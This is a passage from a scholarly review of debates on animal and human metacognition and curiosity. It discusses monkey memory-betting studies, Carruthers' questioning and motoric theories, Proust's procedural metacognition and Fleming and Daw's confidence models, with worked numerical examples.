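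The same caution applies to the link with mindreading. In the 2019 study, mindreading correlated at 0.38 with the accuracy of confidence reports and at 0.09 with opting out. Only the first correlation is significant, but the difference between them is not (p is about 0.15). In 2021, Nicholson and colleagues described correlations of around 0.25 between mindreading and confidence accuracy as modest but reliable, and calculated that they would need 90 people for a good chance of detecting one of 0.26. A correlation of that size between the implicit and explicit tasks would be just as hard to detect in their experiments.

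The better-supported finding is that explicit reports are more vulnerable to difficulties with mindreading. Nicholson and colleagues allow that metacognition might consist of several abilities, and that the two kinds of task might use different ones. Carruthers and Williams reply that, if so, there is little reason to treat what monkeys do as a first step towards human self-awareness. This would be a serious problem for researchers who study monkeys to learn about the origins of human self-awareness, but the monkeys' ability could still be metacognitive.

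### An experiment on information seeking

None of these experiments lets participants look for information before they choose. Carruthers and Williams proposed a dual-task experiment that would. Participants would decide whether to seek information while doing a second task. For some, the second task would be to report their confidence in something else, and for others it would be an equally difficult task that involved no judgement about themselves. If seeking information is metacognitive, the confidence task should interfere with it more than the other task does, but Carruthers and Williams predict that the two tasks will interfere equally.

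This experiment does not appear to have been published. Dunstone, in *Who knows what they know*, came close by having people do simple search tasks while switching between the rules of another task. Dunstone also found no apparent effect of a concurrent task on metacognitive monitoring. But switching between rules burdens general control processes, so the search experiment cannot show whether searching competes with judgements about one's own mind.

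A null result in the proposed experiment would be convincing only with a large sample. It would also be easier to interpret if the researchers showed that the confidence task interferes with some other judgement people make about themselves. Otherwise, the confidence task might be too easy to interfere with anything. And if searching and reporting shared only an early signal, the two tasks might interfere little with each other.

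### Bets that come apart from memory

Experiments on monkeys have tested whether a bet on a memory depends on anything beyond that memory. Miyamoto and colleagues (2017) had macaques judge whether they had seen a picture in an earlier list and then bet on their answer. Brain imaging identified one prefrontal region involved in accurate bets about less recent pictures and another for recent ones. Temporarily inactivating either region made the monkeys' bets on the corresponding memories less accurate but did not impair their recognition of the pictures. In 2018, the same group found that inactivating the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, selectively impaired confidence judgements about pictures the monkeys had not seen, again without impairing recognition.

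*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* cites similar findings by Kwok and colleagues (2019) and Cai and colleagues (2022). Kwok's group found that monkeys' judgements about their memory depended on the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe, but not on the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. When Cai's group briefly disrupted a dorsolateral region with magnetic pulses, an indirect measure of the monkeys' confidence matched their accuracy less well, though their accuracy did not change. The review notes that these results parallel observations in humans.

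These findings are a problem for the simplest version of Carruthers' account of memory tests, in which the monkey's decision depends only on whether it has a memory. Carruthers could answer that the treatments impaired the monkeys' ability to weigh risks. But a general impairment of that kind should affect bets on old and new pictures alike, which is not what Miyamoto and colleagues found. Kwok's result also counts somewhat against this answer, because the orbitofrontal cortex is important for judging what options are worth.

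Mild damage might disrupt betting but not remembering simply because betting is more demanding. Miyamoto's 2017 experiment is the best evidence against this explanation. Inactivating one region affected bets about recent pictures and inactivating the other affected bets about less recent ones, so neither kind of bet can simply have been more fragile. At least some of the processing behind an accurate bet is therefore separate from the processing behind an accurate answer.

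But a separate process need not represent memory as memory. The constructed subject that judged dense and sparse patterns bet high whenever its evidence x was at least 0.5 away from zero. Suppose damage disconnects the bets from x, so that the subject bets high on a random 76 per cent of trials, as often as before. It will still answer correctly 84 per cent of the time, but it will be equally accurate on high and low bets, instead of 91 per cent accurate on high bets and 62 per cent on low ones. The experiment would show that betting depended on a separate process, even though that process only compared x with two fixed cutoffs.

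The same subject can also show the metacognitive illusion found in Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon's monkeys, which were overconfident about high-contrast pictures. If high contrast lowered the subject's cutoff for betting high from 0.5 to 0.2, the subject would bet high on 90 per cent of trials instead of 76, while its accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. The illusion shows that bets can follow a cue that is a poor guide to accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with a monitor that measures only the strength of the memory, but it is consistent with either a mistaken judgement about one's own memory or a better mood brought on by a clear picture.

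Proust counts a separate process that keeps bets in line with accuracy as good evidence for procedural metacognition, so she does not need the stronger conclusion. Carruthers could accept that the process exists and still describe it as appraising a choice. Even the monkeys' bets on unfamiliar pictures could depend on how new the pictures look, rather than on the monkeys knowing that they have no memory of them.

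## Curiosity, questions and metacognition without a self-model

Carruthers' appeal to risk explains why a monkey might decline a test. But when a monkey hasn't seen where the food is, it bends down and looks, which is more than avoiding a gamble. Hunger can't be its only motive, since a hungry monkey could just as easily grab a tube without looking. The usual explanation is that the monkey wants to know where the food is, and *Curious to Know* (Haziza, 2022) defends this account of curiosity in general. But a desire to know is a desire to be in a certain state of mind, so it seems to require a meta-representation. Carruthers, who attributes curiosity even to bees, has looked for a motive that requires less, and has changed his mind about what it involves.

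### Questions as motives

Carruthers proposed in 2018 that a curious animal has a questioning attitude, a motivating state whose content is a question about the world, such as "where the food is", rather than a belief such as "the food is in the left tube". Carruthers and Williams, who developed the idea in 2019, compare these attitudes to emotions. Fear gives someone an urge to run, which they must suppress to stand still, and can also make them plan an escape. A questioning attitude gives an animal an urge to approach, look or sniff, and can also lead it to plan a search. The attitude normally lasts until the animal forms a belief that answers the question.

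Curiosity is triggered when an animal fails to recognise something or to retrieve information it needs. In one example, a hungry bird that stores food searches its memory for a store and finds nothing. This failure prompts the question "where food is", which leads the bird to forage. The bird responds to a gap in its memory, but it only has to represent food and places, not the gap.

People who look before choosing say that they wanted to know. Carruthers and Williams trace this explanation to the concepts we have for describing minds. They think that infants start with a few basic concepts, such as wanting, thinking and seeing, but have none for curiosity. Children later construct one from the others, perhaps as wanting to have a certain thought. As adults, they therefore describe curiosity as a desire about their own minds, whether or not it is one. People could be mistaken about their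 curiosity in this way, though the account doesn't establish that they are.

A better reason to doubt the usual explanation is that so many animals explore. Nagel describes rats that, after 24 hours without food, explored their new bedding before eating the food in front of them. Young bees fly around the hive and learn the landscape before they start to forage. If curiosity is a desire for knowledge, these animals must either have some grasp of what knowledge is or explore for some other reason. Carruthers argues in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) that this is a problem for the whole field, because researchers define curiosity as a desire for knowledge or a motivation to learn.

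Infants' exploration gives some support to the idea that curiosity has a question as its content. Carruthers and Williams cite Stahl and Feigenson's work with 10-month-olds, in which infants who had seen an object apparently pass through a wall banged it on a surface, while those who had seen it stay in the air without support dropped it repeatedly. The first group acted as if they were asking whether the object was solid, and the second as if they were asking whether it would fall. A general urge to handle surprising things would not explain why the two groups handled the object differently.

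### Paying for advance information

Carruthers and Williams argue that curiosity is a motive separate from hunger, citing experiments in which animals give up food to find out sooner whether food is coming. In 2009, Gipson and colleagues found that pigeons preferred an option that brought food half the time to one that brought it three-quarters of the time. The first option reliably signalled, a few seconds ahead, whether there would be food. The pigeons therefore gave up a third of their food for a signal they could not use. Monkeys make similar choices. Carruthers and Williams compare the animals to someone who pays for express mail to learn sooner whether they have won a lottery.

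Wang and Hayden (2019), whose experiment Nagel describes, found that the amount of juice monkeys gave up to learn the outcome of a gamble was proportional to the information they gained. If a gamble pays off with probability p, learning the outcome provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.81 bits when p is 0.75 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. A monkey that would give up ten drops of juice to learn the outcome of an even gamble should therefore give up about eight at 0.75 and five at 0.9.

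But an animal might make such choices because it likes the signal that food is coming, not because it values information. Suppose the chance of food is p, and a signal's appeal is the square of the chance of food it indicates. A signal that settles the gamble has an appeal of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages p. A signal that leaves the gamble open has an appeal of p². The difference, p − p², is also largest at even odds. Carruthers and Williams point out that animals' reward systems respond to the informative option independently of how they respond to the prospect of food. This is evidence that the signal has some value of its own, but that value could still come from its association with food.

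Even if animals value information for its own sake, these experiments support only half of the questioning account. The animal can't know the outcome beforehand on any trial, so its choices don't show that it can tell when it is ignorant. It only needs to represent how likely food is, which is a fact about the gamble.

### From a missing memory to a signal of ignorance

If questioning attitudes work like emotions, they should begin with an appraisal, as fear does when someone sees a bear as dangerous. The obvious appraisal is that one doesn't know something, but that would make the account metacognitive after all.

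*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes two replies by Carruthers. The first uses models in which groups of neurons accumulate evidence for competing possibilities until one reaches a threshold. When a chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent, "the alpha will win" quickly reaches the threshold, and she loses interest. When she hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one, the two possible outcomes inhibit each other and neither reaches the threshold. This makes her curious, although she represents only the possible outcomes of the fight.

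Recognition takes time, however, so this reply needs a point at which recognition counts as having failed. In a constructed example, a cat recognises a mouse when the evidence for "mouse" reaches 1. The evidence builds at 4 per second for a mouse in daylight, 1.25 for a mouse at dusk and 0.5 for a new mechanical toy. The cat therefore recognises the mouse after 0.25 seconds in daylight and 0.8 seconds at dusk, and given 2 seconds it would mistake the toy for a mouse. If curiosity starts only at a deadline, the deadline must be at least 0.8 seconds, or the cat will never recognise a mouse at dusk. The cat then can't become curious about the toy until at least 0.8 seconds have passed, yet curiosity often starts almost at once.

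Carruthers' second reply, which he now prefers, adds a separate group of neurons that signals ignorance and competes with the others. Suppose that in the cat, this signal builds at 4 minus the rate for "mouse". It doesn't build for a mouse in daylight, but for the toy it reaches the threshold after 0.29 seconds, and the cat investigates. However, it also reaches the threshold first at dusk, after 0.36 seconds, so the cat will inspect a mouse it would have recognised if it had waited. Carruthers cites a model by Dufau and colleagues (2012) of tasks where people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. The model has a separate accumulator for "not a word" that builds up when recognition fails.

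Carruthers had another reason to change his account. As Nagel explains, he argues that animals can learn which ways of investigating work only if finding an answer rewards them. A monkey looking for food is rewarded by the food, but an animal that explores out of curiosity needs some other sign that exploring has worked. Carruthers therefore adds a signal with the content "learning is happening" to the one with the content "not known".

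### Two cases of model-free metacognition

In 2022, Carruthers and Williams included such signals in a general account of model-free metacognition, which requires no self-model. They consider four possible cases in animals and accept two. One is a representation with the content "unknown", which they find in failed memory searches and in emotions such as curiosity and interest. The other is a signal of mental effort.

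In the 2019 account, the food-storing bird's search fails and the bird then has a question. The new account adds that the failed search involves a representation with the content "unknown". This represents the bird's ignorance without classifying it as ignorance, a crude form of meta-representation that Carruthers and Williams already allowed for in 2019. They therefore didn't have to change their standard for metacognition to reach a different conclusion about curiosity.

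They still deny that the tests used on animals are evidence of even a simplified self-model. A signal of ignorance that only triggers curiosity could operate without the resources people use to judge their confidence. The dual-task experiment they proposed in 2019 is therefore less decisive than it first seemed. The equal interference they predicted would count against a shared self-model but would be compatible with the "unknown" signal they now accept.

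Their other case concerns decisions about how hard to think. They argue that such decisions depend on a graded signal of how far an animal's executive resources, such as attention and working memory, are engaged. In a simple constructed version, the value of a task is

V − kE,

where V is the reward, E is how fully the task engages these resources, from 0 to 1, and k is how much the animal dislikes the effort. With k at 2, a hard task with a reward of 3 and an E of 0.8 is worth 1.4, and an easy task with a reward of 2 and an E of 0.2 is worth 1.6. The animal chooses the easy task. If practice lowers the hard task's E to 0.4, its value rises to 2.2 and the animal switches, although neither the task nor the reward has changed.

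An animal could also avoid a hard task because it takes longer or leads to more errors. To show that animals respond to effort itself, an experiment would have to vary how much attention or memory a task requires while keeping time and accuracy equal. In 2021, Carruthers argued that appraisals of mental effort are the most plausible example of metacognition without a theory of mind. They are promising because an effort signal measures something happening in the animal, whereas "unknown" might describe the thing it is looking at. But the animal can't tell from its effort whether it knows the answer, because it may work hard on a problem it can solve or guess without any effort. Effort appraisals therefore do little to explain why monkeys look when they haven't seen the food.

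### Feelings, surprise and the aim of curiosity

Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, also think that curiosity starts with a signal that requires no concepts, in their case one of one's own need for information. They think this signal produces a distinctive feeling, which drives the search. Their account fits Proust's defence of procedural metacognition. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts the signal but finds no reason to give the feeling a basic role. The feeling might explain why people report being curious, but it is probably less common among animals than curiosity itself.

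Research on people gives some support to the idea that feelings affect curiosity. People's curiosity varies with states such as being sure they don't know an answer, thinking they might recognise it or having it on the tip of their tongue. In a survey in *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity* (Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom, 2017), however, people expected to have the same urge to look up the answer in all three states. *Piquing Curiosity* links feelings similar to déjà vu to greater curiosity and more information seeking, and discusses the suggestion that curiosity comes from feeling close to an answer. Nagel cites a 2009 experiment by Kang and colleagues in which most people's curiosity about trivia questions peaked when they were moderately confident of the answer.

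These findings are hard to explain if curiosity depends on a signal that simply grows as recognition fails. In the cat, that signal would grow fastest for an object unlike anything the cat had ever seen. If human curiosity worked the same way, people should be most curious about questions that bring nothing to mind. Carruthers can reply that ignorance leads to curiosity only if it also seems relevant to one's goals or interests. A feeling of being close to an answer explains the pattern more directly. However, a partly retrieved answer might produce both the feeling and the curiosity, without the feeling causing the search.

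Nagel objects that Carruthers wavers over what animal curiosity is for. In one passage, he writes that curiosity is satisfied in an adaptive way only when the animal comes to know the answer. In another, he writes that its adaptive function is to acquire a belief that answers the question. These accounts give different verdicts when a cat wrongly decides that a toy is a mouse and stops investigating. Its curiosity has succeeded if the function is to acquire beliefs, but failed if the function is to acquire knowledge. Nagel doubts that the belief account can explain why curiosity is useful, since there is no general advantage in being decisive but wrong. She acknowledges that Carruthers could reply that natural selection has favoured ways of investigating that usually lead to the truth.

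Nagel also doubts that curiosity always begins with a failure to recognise something. A sealed letter looks the same every day, yet one can become increasingly curious about its contents. Carruthers could say that one recognises the envelope but not what is inside. It is harder for him to explain why animals seek out new things, as when rats cross an electrified floor to explore. Relevance to existing interests doesn't explain every case either. Hsee and Ruan (2016) left people alone with novelty pens, some of which gave a mild electric shock when clicked. The participants probably had no special interest in pens, but on average they clicked 4.16 that might give a shock, 1.69 that were safe and 1.03 that were certain to give one.

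Nagel herself thinks curiosity is a desire for knowledge, even in animals that have no concept of knowledge. She describes it as an appetite for surprise. Animals learn by correcting their predictions, so they tend to gain knowledge when something surprises them. An animal that finds surprise rewarding will therefore seek out situations where it can learn. It soon loses interest in a dark room, which holds no surprises. She argues that television static is boring too, because nobody has particular expectations about the next pattern of dots. But an animal that tried to predict every dot would be surprised all the time. To lose interest, it would need a signal that its predictions were not improving, which would be close to Carruthers' signal that learning is happening.

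Whether surprise is metacognitive depends on how one interprets an error signal. Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that signals of the difference between expected and actual reward represent representations. The agent with the lookup table computes this difference whenever it updates a value. If Shea is right, even this agent has a meta-representation, although it concerns an expected reward and not whether the agent knows where the food is. Carruthers has criticised some of Shea's suggestions about this kind of metacognition.

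### Curiosity without questions

Another problem for the questioning account is how animals weigh curiosity against other motives. When someone sees a cake as delicious, the cake becomes attractive, and when they see a bear as dangerous, its approach seems bad. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that the question "what the bear will do" doesn't seem good or bad in the same way. Yet a person may be both afraid of a bear and curious about it, and has to decide whether to stay. To compare the two motives, they might have to imagine how rewarding it would be to learn the answer, which would make the decision metacognitive again.

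Questions also don't fit well with gradual learning. A young rat in a new maze explores less and less as it becomes familiar with the corridors. If its question were "What is around here?", finding the first corner would answer it. "What are the main landmarks, in enough detail to find my way?" could be partially answered, but a rat is less likely to represent anything so complex.

In the motoric theory, the signal of ignorance directly activates urges to attend to, approach, sniff or handle something, without a question in between. The animal's brain also predicts what these actions would be like, as it does for other movements, and evaluates the prediction using innate preferences and past rewards. Approaching the unfamiliar object then seems attractive, and the animal can weigh this attraction against fear or hunger. As the animal learns, both the signal and the urge to explore weaken.

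| Version | What starts the search | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| First questioning account | A failure to recognise or retrieve something | A question, such as "where the food is" |
| Questioning account with a separate signal | A signal of ignorance | A question |
| Motoric theory | A signal of ignorance | Urges to investigate, and the appeal of doing so |

Children could learn to ask questions the way they learn any other useful action. A parent reading a story might say "What will little-bear do?" and turn the page, which satisfies the child's curiosity. The child learns that such words tend to come before an answer and begins to use them when curious.

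The theory removes the need for concepts such as "where" and "who", but it has more trouble explaining the infants who banged one object and dropped another. A signal that only became stronger or weaker could not determine which action they took. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* allows the urges to depend on the nature of the animal's ignorance and on the situation. For example, the infants' expectation that objects are solid might still be active after the surprise and prompt them to bang the object. But an ignorance signal combined with an active expectation serves much of the function of the question "whether it is solid". On this theory, the combination could be called an implicit question, but the signal, the urges and the reward already explain the behaviour. For these infants, the two theories differ mainly in how they describe the same process.

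### What "unknown" describes

Carruthers's two later accounts no longer rely on questions, but both require the signal to be about ignorance. Even in his own example of a cat meeting a mechanical toy, the signal is not obviously about ignorance. Nagel quotes his description of the rival groups of neurons, which stand for "mouse", "ball", "paper on string" and "not known". The first three describe the toy. The fourth competes with them to classify it, so it is most naturally read as describing the toy too, as something like "none of these".

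The comparison with word recognition supports the same conclusion. If a reader doesn't recognize the rare word "quoin" and answers "not a word", the task counts her answer as an error. But if the accumulator behind her answer meant "I don't know this word", it would be correct. Dufau and colleagues' model is therefore evidence that a separate signal can respond to failures of recognition, but not that such a signal is about the reader.

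We can compare possible meanings of the signal by asking when the signal would be correct under each one. The table does this for three cases in the constructed example. In the last case, the cat settles on "mouse" too quickly, so the signal never becomes strong.

| Case | "A new kind of thing" | "Nothing recognised yet" | "Not known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New toy, strong signal | Correct | Correct | Correct |
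| Familiar mouse at dusk, strong signal | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| New toy taken for a mouse, weak signal | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

If the signal's function is to make the cat look when looking would help, the mouse at dusk counts against the first meaning, because the mouse is not a new kind of thing but the cat still benefits from a closer look. The mistaken cat doesn't know what the toy is, but the signal stays weak because the cat has settled on one of the competing answers. The signal therefore tracks indecision more closely than ignorance, so Nagel's distinction between belief and knowledge matters for what the signal represents as well as for what curiosity aims at.

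Carruthers argues that the signal represents ignorance because it carries information about ignorance and this information makes the resulting investigation useful. On this view, the mistaken cat's signal has failed to perform its function. But the signal could instead mean "worth a closer look", which describes the toy and would be correct or wrong in the same cases as "not known". According to Nagel, Carruthers himself holds that the signal is directive as well as descriptive, so it is partly an instruction to investigate.

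The two meanings differ when the animal doesn't know something that doesn't matter to it. A walker with no interest in wildlife may fail to recognise an animal in a tree and carry on walking. If the signal were still strong in her brain, it would be hard to interpret as "worth a closer look". Carruthers has written that the signal isn't enough for curiosity unless the ignorance also seems relevant, which suggests that the signal could occur in the walker. But *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes a version in which the accumulator for ignorance becomes active only alongside others that have already passed a test of relevance. If so, the signal would not appear in the walker, and the two meanings would be much harder to separate.

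Failed memory searches seem to offer Carruthers and Williams a better case. The food-storing bird has no unfamiliar object in front of it, and when it forgets where a store is, only its memory has changed. But a representation can depend on the animal without being about the animal. A tube may be out of reach for a young monkey but not for an adult, and the young monkey can see it as out of reach without thinking about the length of its own arm. Similarly, the bird could represent a location as "unknown" without thinking about its own memory. The same applies to mental effort, since a task may seem less demanding after practice just as a box seems lighter after weight training.

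The bird would also go out to forage if it concluded from the missing memory that it had no store, an inference of the kind that Mazor discusses, so its behaviour doesn't even show that it treats the location as unknown. Unlike a bird that had concluded it had no store, one that treated the location as unknown might have reason to return to places where it usually stores food and try to remember again. Such a return would be evidence that the bird distinguishes having forgotten a store from having none. It would still leave open whether the bird represents its own forgetting or only a store at an unknown place, because the same signal would be present in both cases.

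## When an internal signal is about one's own knowledge

Researchers can agree about what causes a signal and what it leads to, yet disagree about whether it is about the animal's own mind, because they have different standards for what counts. A hypothetical case makes these standards easier to compare. A monkey has seen a picture and will soon have to pick it out from several others. While the screen is empty, a signal in its brain varies with how well the monkey can retrieve the picture. If the signal is weak, the monkey asks to see the picture again. The experiments on memory strength suggest that real monkeys have a signal like this.

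### Standing above a process and being about it

Carruthers distinguishes processes that monitor or control other processes from processes that represent them. He and Williams use attention to show that a process can control another without representing it, since attention controls perception in this way. Similarly, someone who tries to remember what was on a screen is controlling their memory, but on Carruthers's account they only need to ask a question about the screen, not about their memory.

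Carruthers and Williams argue that monitoring isn't enough either. The brain checks sights, sounds and memories outside the focus of attention, and redirects attention to any that seem relevant enough. At a party, for example, a guest may notice her own name in a conversation behind her. Her brain is monitoring what she hears, but nothing in this process is about her hearing it.

The monkey's signal is different because it responds to how retrievable a memory is, not to what the memory shows. It would be the same for equally retrievable memories of a banana and a boat. This doesn't show that the signal represents retrievability, because a signal can respond to something without representing it.

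Carruthers and Williams allow the crude kind of representation in their bear example, but they also allow one process to represent another without concepts, as a person can see a shade of red without having a concept of that shade. They later accepted a representation with the content "unknown" in failed memory searches, so they could in principle accept the monkey's signal too. Their distinction requires the signal to represent the memory but provides no way to find out whether it does.

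### A weak memory or a difficult test

Perner sets a higher standard, which fits his distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan explains in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that, for Perner, metacognition requires thinking about one's own mind using concepts of mental states, such as remembering or being unsure. A signal can make the monkey look without any such thought.

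In a 2012 chapter on the minimal criteria for metacognition, Perner also argued that an animal that declines a test may be judging the test to be difficult. That judgment need not be about the animal's own mind, even though a test's difficulty depends on who takes it. Whether a room feels hot also depends on who is in it, but "this room is hot" is not a thought about one's own mind. This explanation is compatible with the transfer experiments that count against simple learned cues, since completely new tests can be difficult too. In the constructed case, the weak signal would mean that the coming test is hard.

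### Feelings that guide thinking

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, sets a lower standard for procedural metacognition. She holds, as in her account of memory search, that the brain learns to turn cues, such as how many alternatives come to mind, into a feeling of confidence or doubt. This feeling guides the next decision without representing the content of the memory.

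By this standard, the monkey's signal counts only if it produces a feeling that the monkey can use to decide what to do. The signal would not count if, when weak, it made the monkey press the button as automatically as a puff of air makes it blink. Proust's evidence that animals have such feelings is indirect. She argues that monkeys weigh how sure they are against rewards and risks, that feelings provide a common currency for this, and that the brain areas involved are similar in humans. But the agent with the lookup table also compares looking and choosing in a common currency, expected reward, and it doesn't need feelings to do so.

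Proust also denies that behaviour of this kind depends directly on the strength of a memory. She cites a 2016 experiment by Goupil and Kouider in which infants aged 12 and 18 months pointed to one of two boxes and then searched it for a toy. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long the infants kept searching. Proust argues that if memory strength determined their persistence, it should vary only with how long they had to remember the location, but it also depended on whether they had pointed to the right box. However, memories can differ in strength even after the same delay. A stronger memory would make an infant both more likely to point correctly and more willing to keep searching, without a separate sense of confidence.

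In *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, the philosopher Gary Comstock (2019) would accept only part of Proust's position. He thinks metacognition is conscious by definition and always involves some feeling. But he also thinks it involves awareness of oneself, and he would rather call research on "implicit metacognition" research on cognition.

### Objections to procedural metacognition

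Carruthers objects that Proust's standard makes metacognition trivial. If predicting and correcting one's own processing is enough, then the systems that control movement and combine the senses are metacognitive too. Langland-Hassan raises a similar problem for the view that representing one's own states without concepts is enough. The brain constantly compares the predicted and actual results of movements, so on that view swatting a fly would involve metacognition.

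Proust replies to Carruthers that metacognition is something an individual does, using feelings they can act on or ignore, whereas the brain combines the senses automatically. She also requires the activity to aim at information. Someone about to jump over a stream normally wonders "can I jump?", not "do I know enough to jump?" The monkey's request to see the picture again does aim at information, so her reply rules out fly-swatting but not the monkey's request.

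Difficulty is a harder problem for Proust. She accepts Hampton's rule that an animal in a metacognition test must not be responding to a cue in its environment, but Langland-Hassan objects that she doesn't explain why difficulty isn't such a cue. In her model, one process collects evidence for each answer, and another uses past successes and failures to adjust how much evidence is enough. He argues that the second process could equally be described as learning how difficult a test can be and still be worth taking. Proust writes in 2019 that people experience metacognitive feelings as "this is difficult" or "this looks correct" rather than merely as facts about themselves, as we would expect from Perner's explanation.

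Langland-Hassan also criticises Proust's claim that the feelings represent neural properties of a thought's "vehicle", the physical state that carries the thought, rather than its content. He argues that the feelings can't be about neurons in particular, because a computer could also perform the calculation her model describes. But the feelings could instead represent how retrievable a memory is, which differs from what the memory is about and is a property that a computer's memory could also have.

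Langland-Hassan's own proposal makes the animal experiments relevant even if they test only judgements of difficulty. To find out whether you believe that it is raining in San Francisco, you can usually just consider whether it is raining there. If it is, you can conclude that you believe so. Philosophers call this an ascent routine. It doesn't explain how you discover that you have no opinion, because you can't infer that from any fact about the weather. Langland-Hassan suggests adding the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". The monkey's signal would then be about the test, but people would use the same kind of signal to discover their own ignorance.

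For Langland-Hassan's rule to work, "difficult" must mean something like "no answer is coming". Multiplying 17 by 24 in your head is hard, but you can know the answer afterwards. When asked for a stranger's phone number, you make no such effort, because you realise at once that you don't know it. This meaning of "difficult" brings back the question of whether the signal is about the test or one's memory. Arango-Muñoz presents the philosopher Jérôme Dokic's argument that ascent routines can't explain all the ways people attribute mental states to themselves, and proposes that feelings can prompt some of these attributions.

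Greely (2021), in *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, finds no reason to accept another part of Proust's view, that such feelings come from a separate, primitive mechanism that uses its own cues. For example, its supporters have cited experiments on familiarity that counted how often people wrongly said they recognised something. Greely points out that such errors measure memory, not feelings about memory. Proust's article came out two years earlier and does not address his criticism. Her evidence from children mainly shows that their implicit confidence can be accurate when their explicit reports are not, which doesn't establish that implicit confidence needs its own mechanism.

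Greely still thinks the feelings may be a form of metacognition without concepts. He calls a mental state or process metacognitive if it is about another one, wherever it comes from. So the monkey's signal could come straight from the memory and still be metacognitive, as long as it was about the memory.

### Signals of error and reliability

According to Langland-Hassan, the philosopher Nicholas Shea decides what a signal is about by combining empirical evidence with the theory that what a signal represents depends on its function. This helps to explain Shea's claim that reward prediction errors represent representations. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 and receives 1, so its error signal is 0.5. If it had expected 0.9, the same reward would have produced an error of 0.1. The signal depends on the stored estimate as well as on the reward, and its function is to correct that estimate,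 so it is natural to interpret it as representing the estimate as too low. One could still interpret it as "more food than usual", which is about food rather than about the estimate.

The monkey's signal affects its memory less directly. When the signal is weak, the monkey looks again, which restores the memory. If the signal's function is to get weak memories restored, Shea's reasoning supports the view that it represents the memory as weak. If its function is only to make the monkey look when looking will bring more food, the signal could equally mean "worth another look".

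Shea, Boldt and colleagues give a simpler rule in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014). A signal carries metacognitive information if it correlates with some property of a cognitive process. It becomes a metacognitive representation if the brain also uses this information to control cognition. In their example, the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line, and the variance in firing rate across the neurons indicates how reliable this representation is. If the brain relies less on the representation of length when the variance is high, then the variance represents how reliable that representation is.

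This rule includes a great deal of ordinary perception. Suppose that vision indicates that a block is 50 millimetres high, with a variance of 1, and touch indicates 56 millimetres, with a variance of 2. The best combined estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance:

(50/1 + 56/2) / (1/1 + 1/2) = 52 millimetres.

Shea and colleagues would say that a brain that used the variances in this way was using metacognitive representations. Proust specifically excludes this kind of combination because it happens automatically. The monkey's signal easily meets Shea and colleagues' test, since it carries information about the memory and controls whether the monkey looks for more information.

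Shea and colleagues assign such signals to system 1, a group of fast, automatic processes that don't depend on working memory. They accept that simple learning from reward could produce this kind of metacognition. System 2 is slower and conscious, and lets people say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". Shea and colleagues suggest that it evolved to help people work together. For instance, two people who see something differently can rely more on whoever is surer. Comstock thinks this is better described as communication or group action.

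To test for system 2 metacognition in animals, Shea and colleagues propose training an animal to bet on its answers and then reversing the payoffs, so that betting on an answer earns the reward when the answer is probably wrong. They argue that an animal with system 2 metacognition should be able to learn this. But a Q-learner that used the signal's strength as a cue could also learn it, by slowly correcting the value of each bet. A more revealing result would be an animal that experienced the new payoffs only when unsure and then also changed its bets when confident.

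### A model of one's own choices

In *Self-evaluation of decision-making* (2017), Fleming and Daw model what a system has to calculate to judge its own choices. In their models, the world is in one of two equally likely states, d = +1 or d = −1, like the dense and sparse patterns earlier. The system makes a choice, a, which is also +1 or −1. Its confidence, z, is the probability that its choice matches the state.

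In the first-order model, a single piece of evidence, X, determines both the choice and the confidence:

X ~ N(d, σ²)

a = +1 if X > 0, otherwise −1

z = P(d = a | X)

The first line means that X is normally distributed around d with variance σ². If σ is 1, z is 1/(1 + e^(−2|X|)), the same formula as for the constructed subject that judged patterns. Confidence can't fall below 50 per cent, because the system always chooses the answer that X makes more likely.

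In the second-order model, one piece of evidence, X_act, determines the choice, and a different but related one, X_conf, informs the confidence. Their noise levels are σ_act and σ_conf, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of noise. The system doesn't have access to X_act when it judges its choice, but it knows what it chose:

z = P(d = a | X_conf, a)

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

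The first factor on the right measures how well the evidence fits a given state of the world. The second is the probability that the system would have made this choice in that state, averaged over the possible values of X_act.

The following table shows the result when the system chooses "dense", both noise levels are 1 and ρ is 0.6.

| X_conf | Probability of "dense" from X_conf alone | Confidence after choosing "dense" |
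|---|---|---|
| +1 | 88% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| −1 | 12% | 34% |

In the middle row, X_conf favours neither answer, but the choice is evidence that the pattern is dense, because the system is usually right. In the bottom row, X_conf outweighs that evidence, so the system concludes that it has probably made a mistake.

Only the second-order model contains a model of the chooser, the term P(a | X_conf, d), which predicts the system's own choices. The first-order system also uses a noise level to turn X into a probability, but that noise level describes how well the evidence indicates the pattern. In the second-order model, if the two kinds of noise were independent and X_conf were 0, confidence would equal the chooser's usual accuracy, which is 84 per cent when σ_act is 1. If σ_act doubled and X_conf stayed the same, both confidence and accuracy would fall to 69 per cent.

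Fleming and Daw point out that the system could use the same calculation to judge someone else's choice. This fits Carruthers' view that people judge their confidence by applying mindreading to themselves, although the calculation doesn't require a concept of mind. It does require a very limited self-model, which predicts what the system would choose and how often it would be wrong.

### What separates the two models

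People often notice their own mistakes immediately. The first-order model can't explain this, but explaining it does not require a second-order model. Fleming and Daw also describe a post-decisional model, in which evidence continues to accumulate after the choice. If the evidence is 0.3 when the system chooses "dense" and the next sample is −1.5, the total is −1.2, and the probability that the pattern is dense falls to 8 per cent. The system can detect its error from the additional evidence without modelling how it chose.

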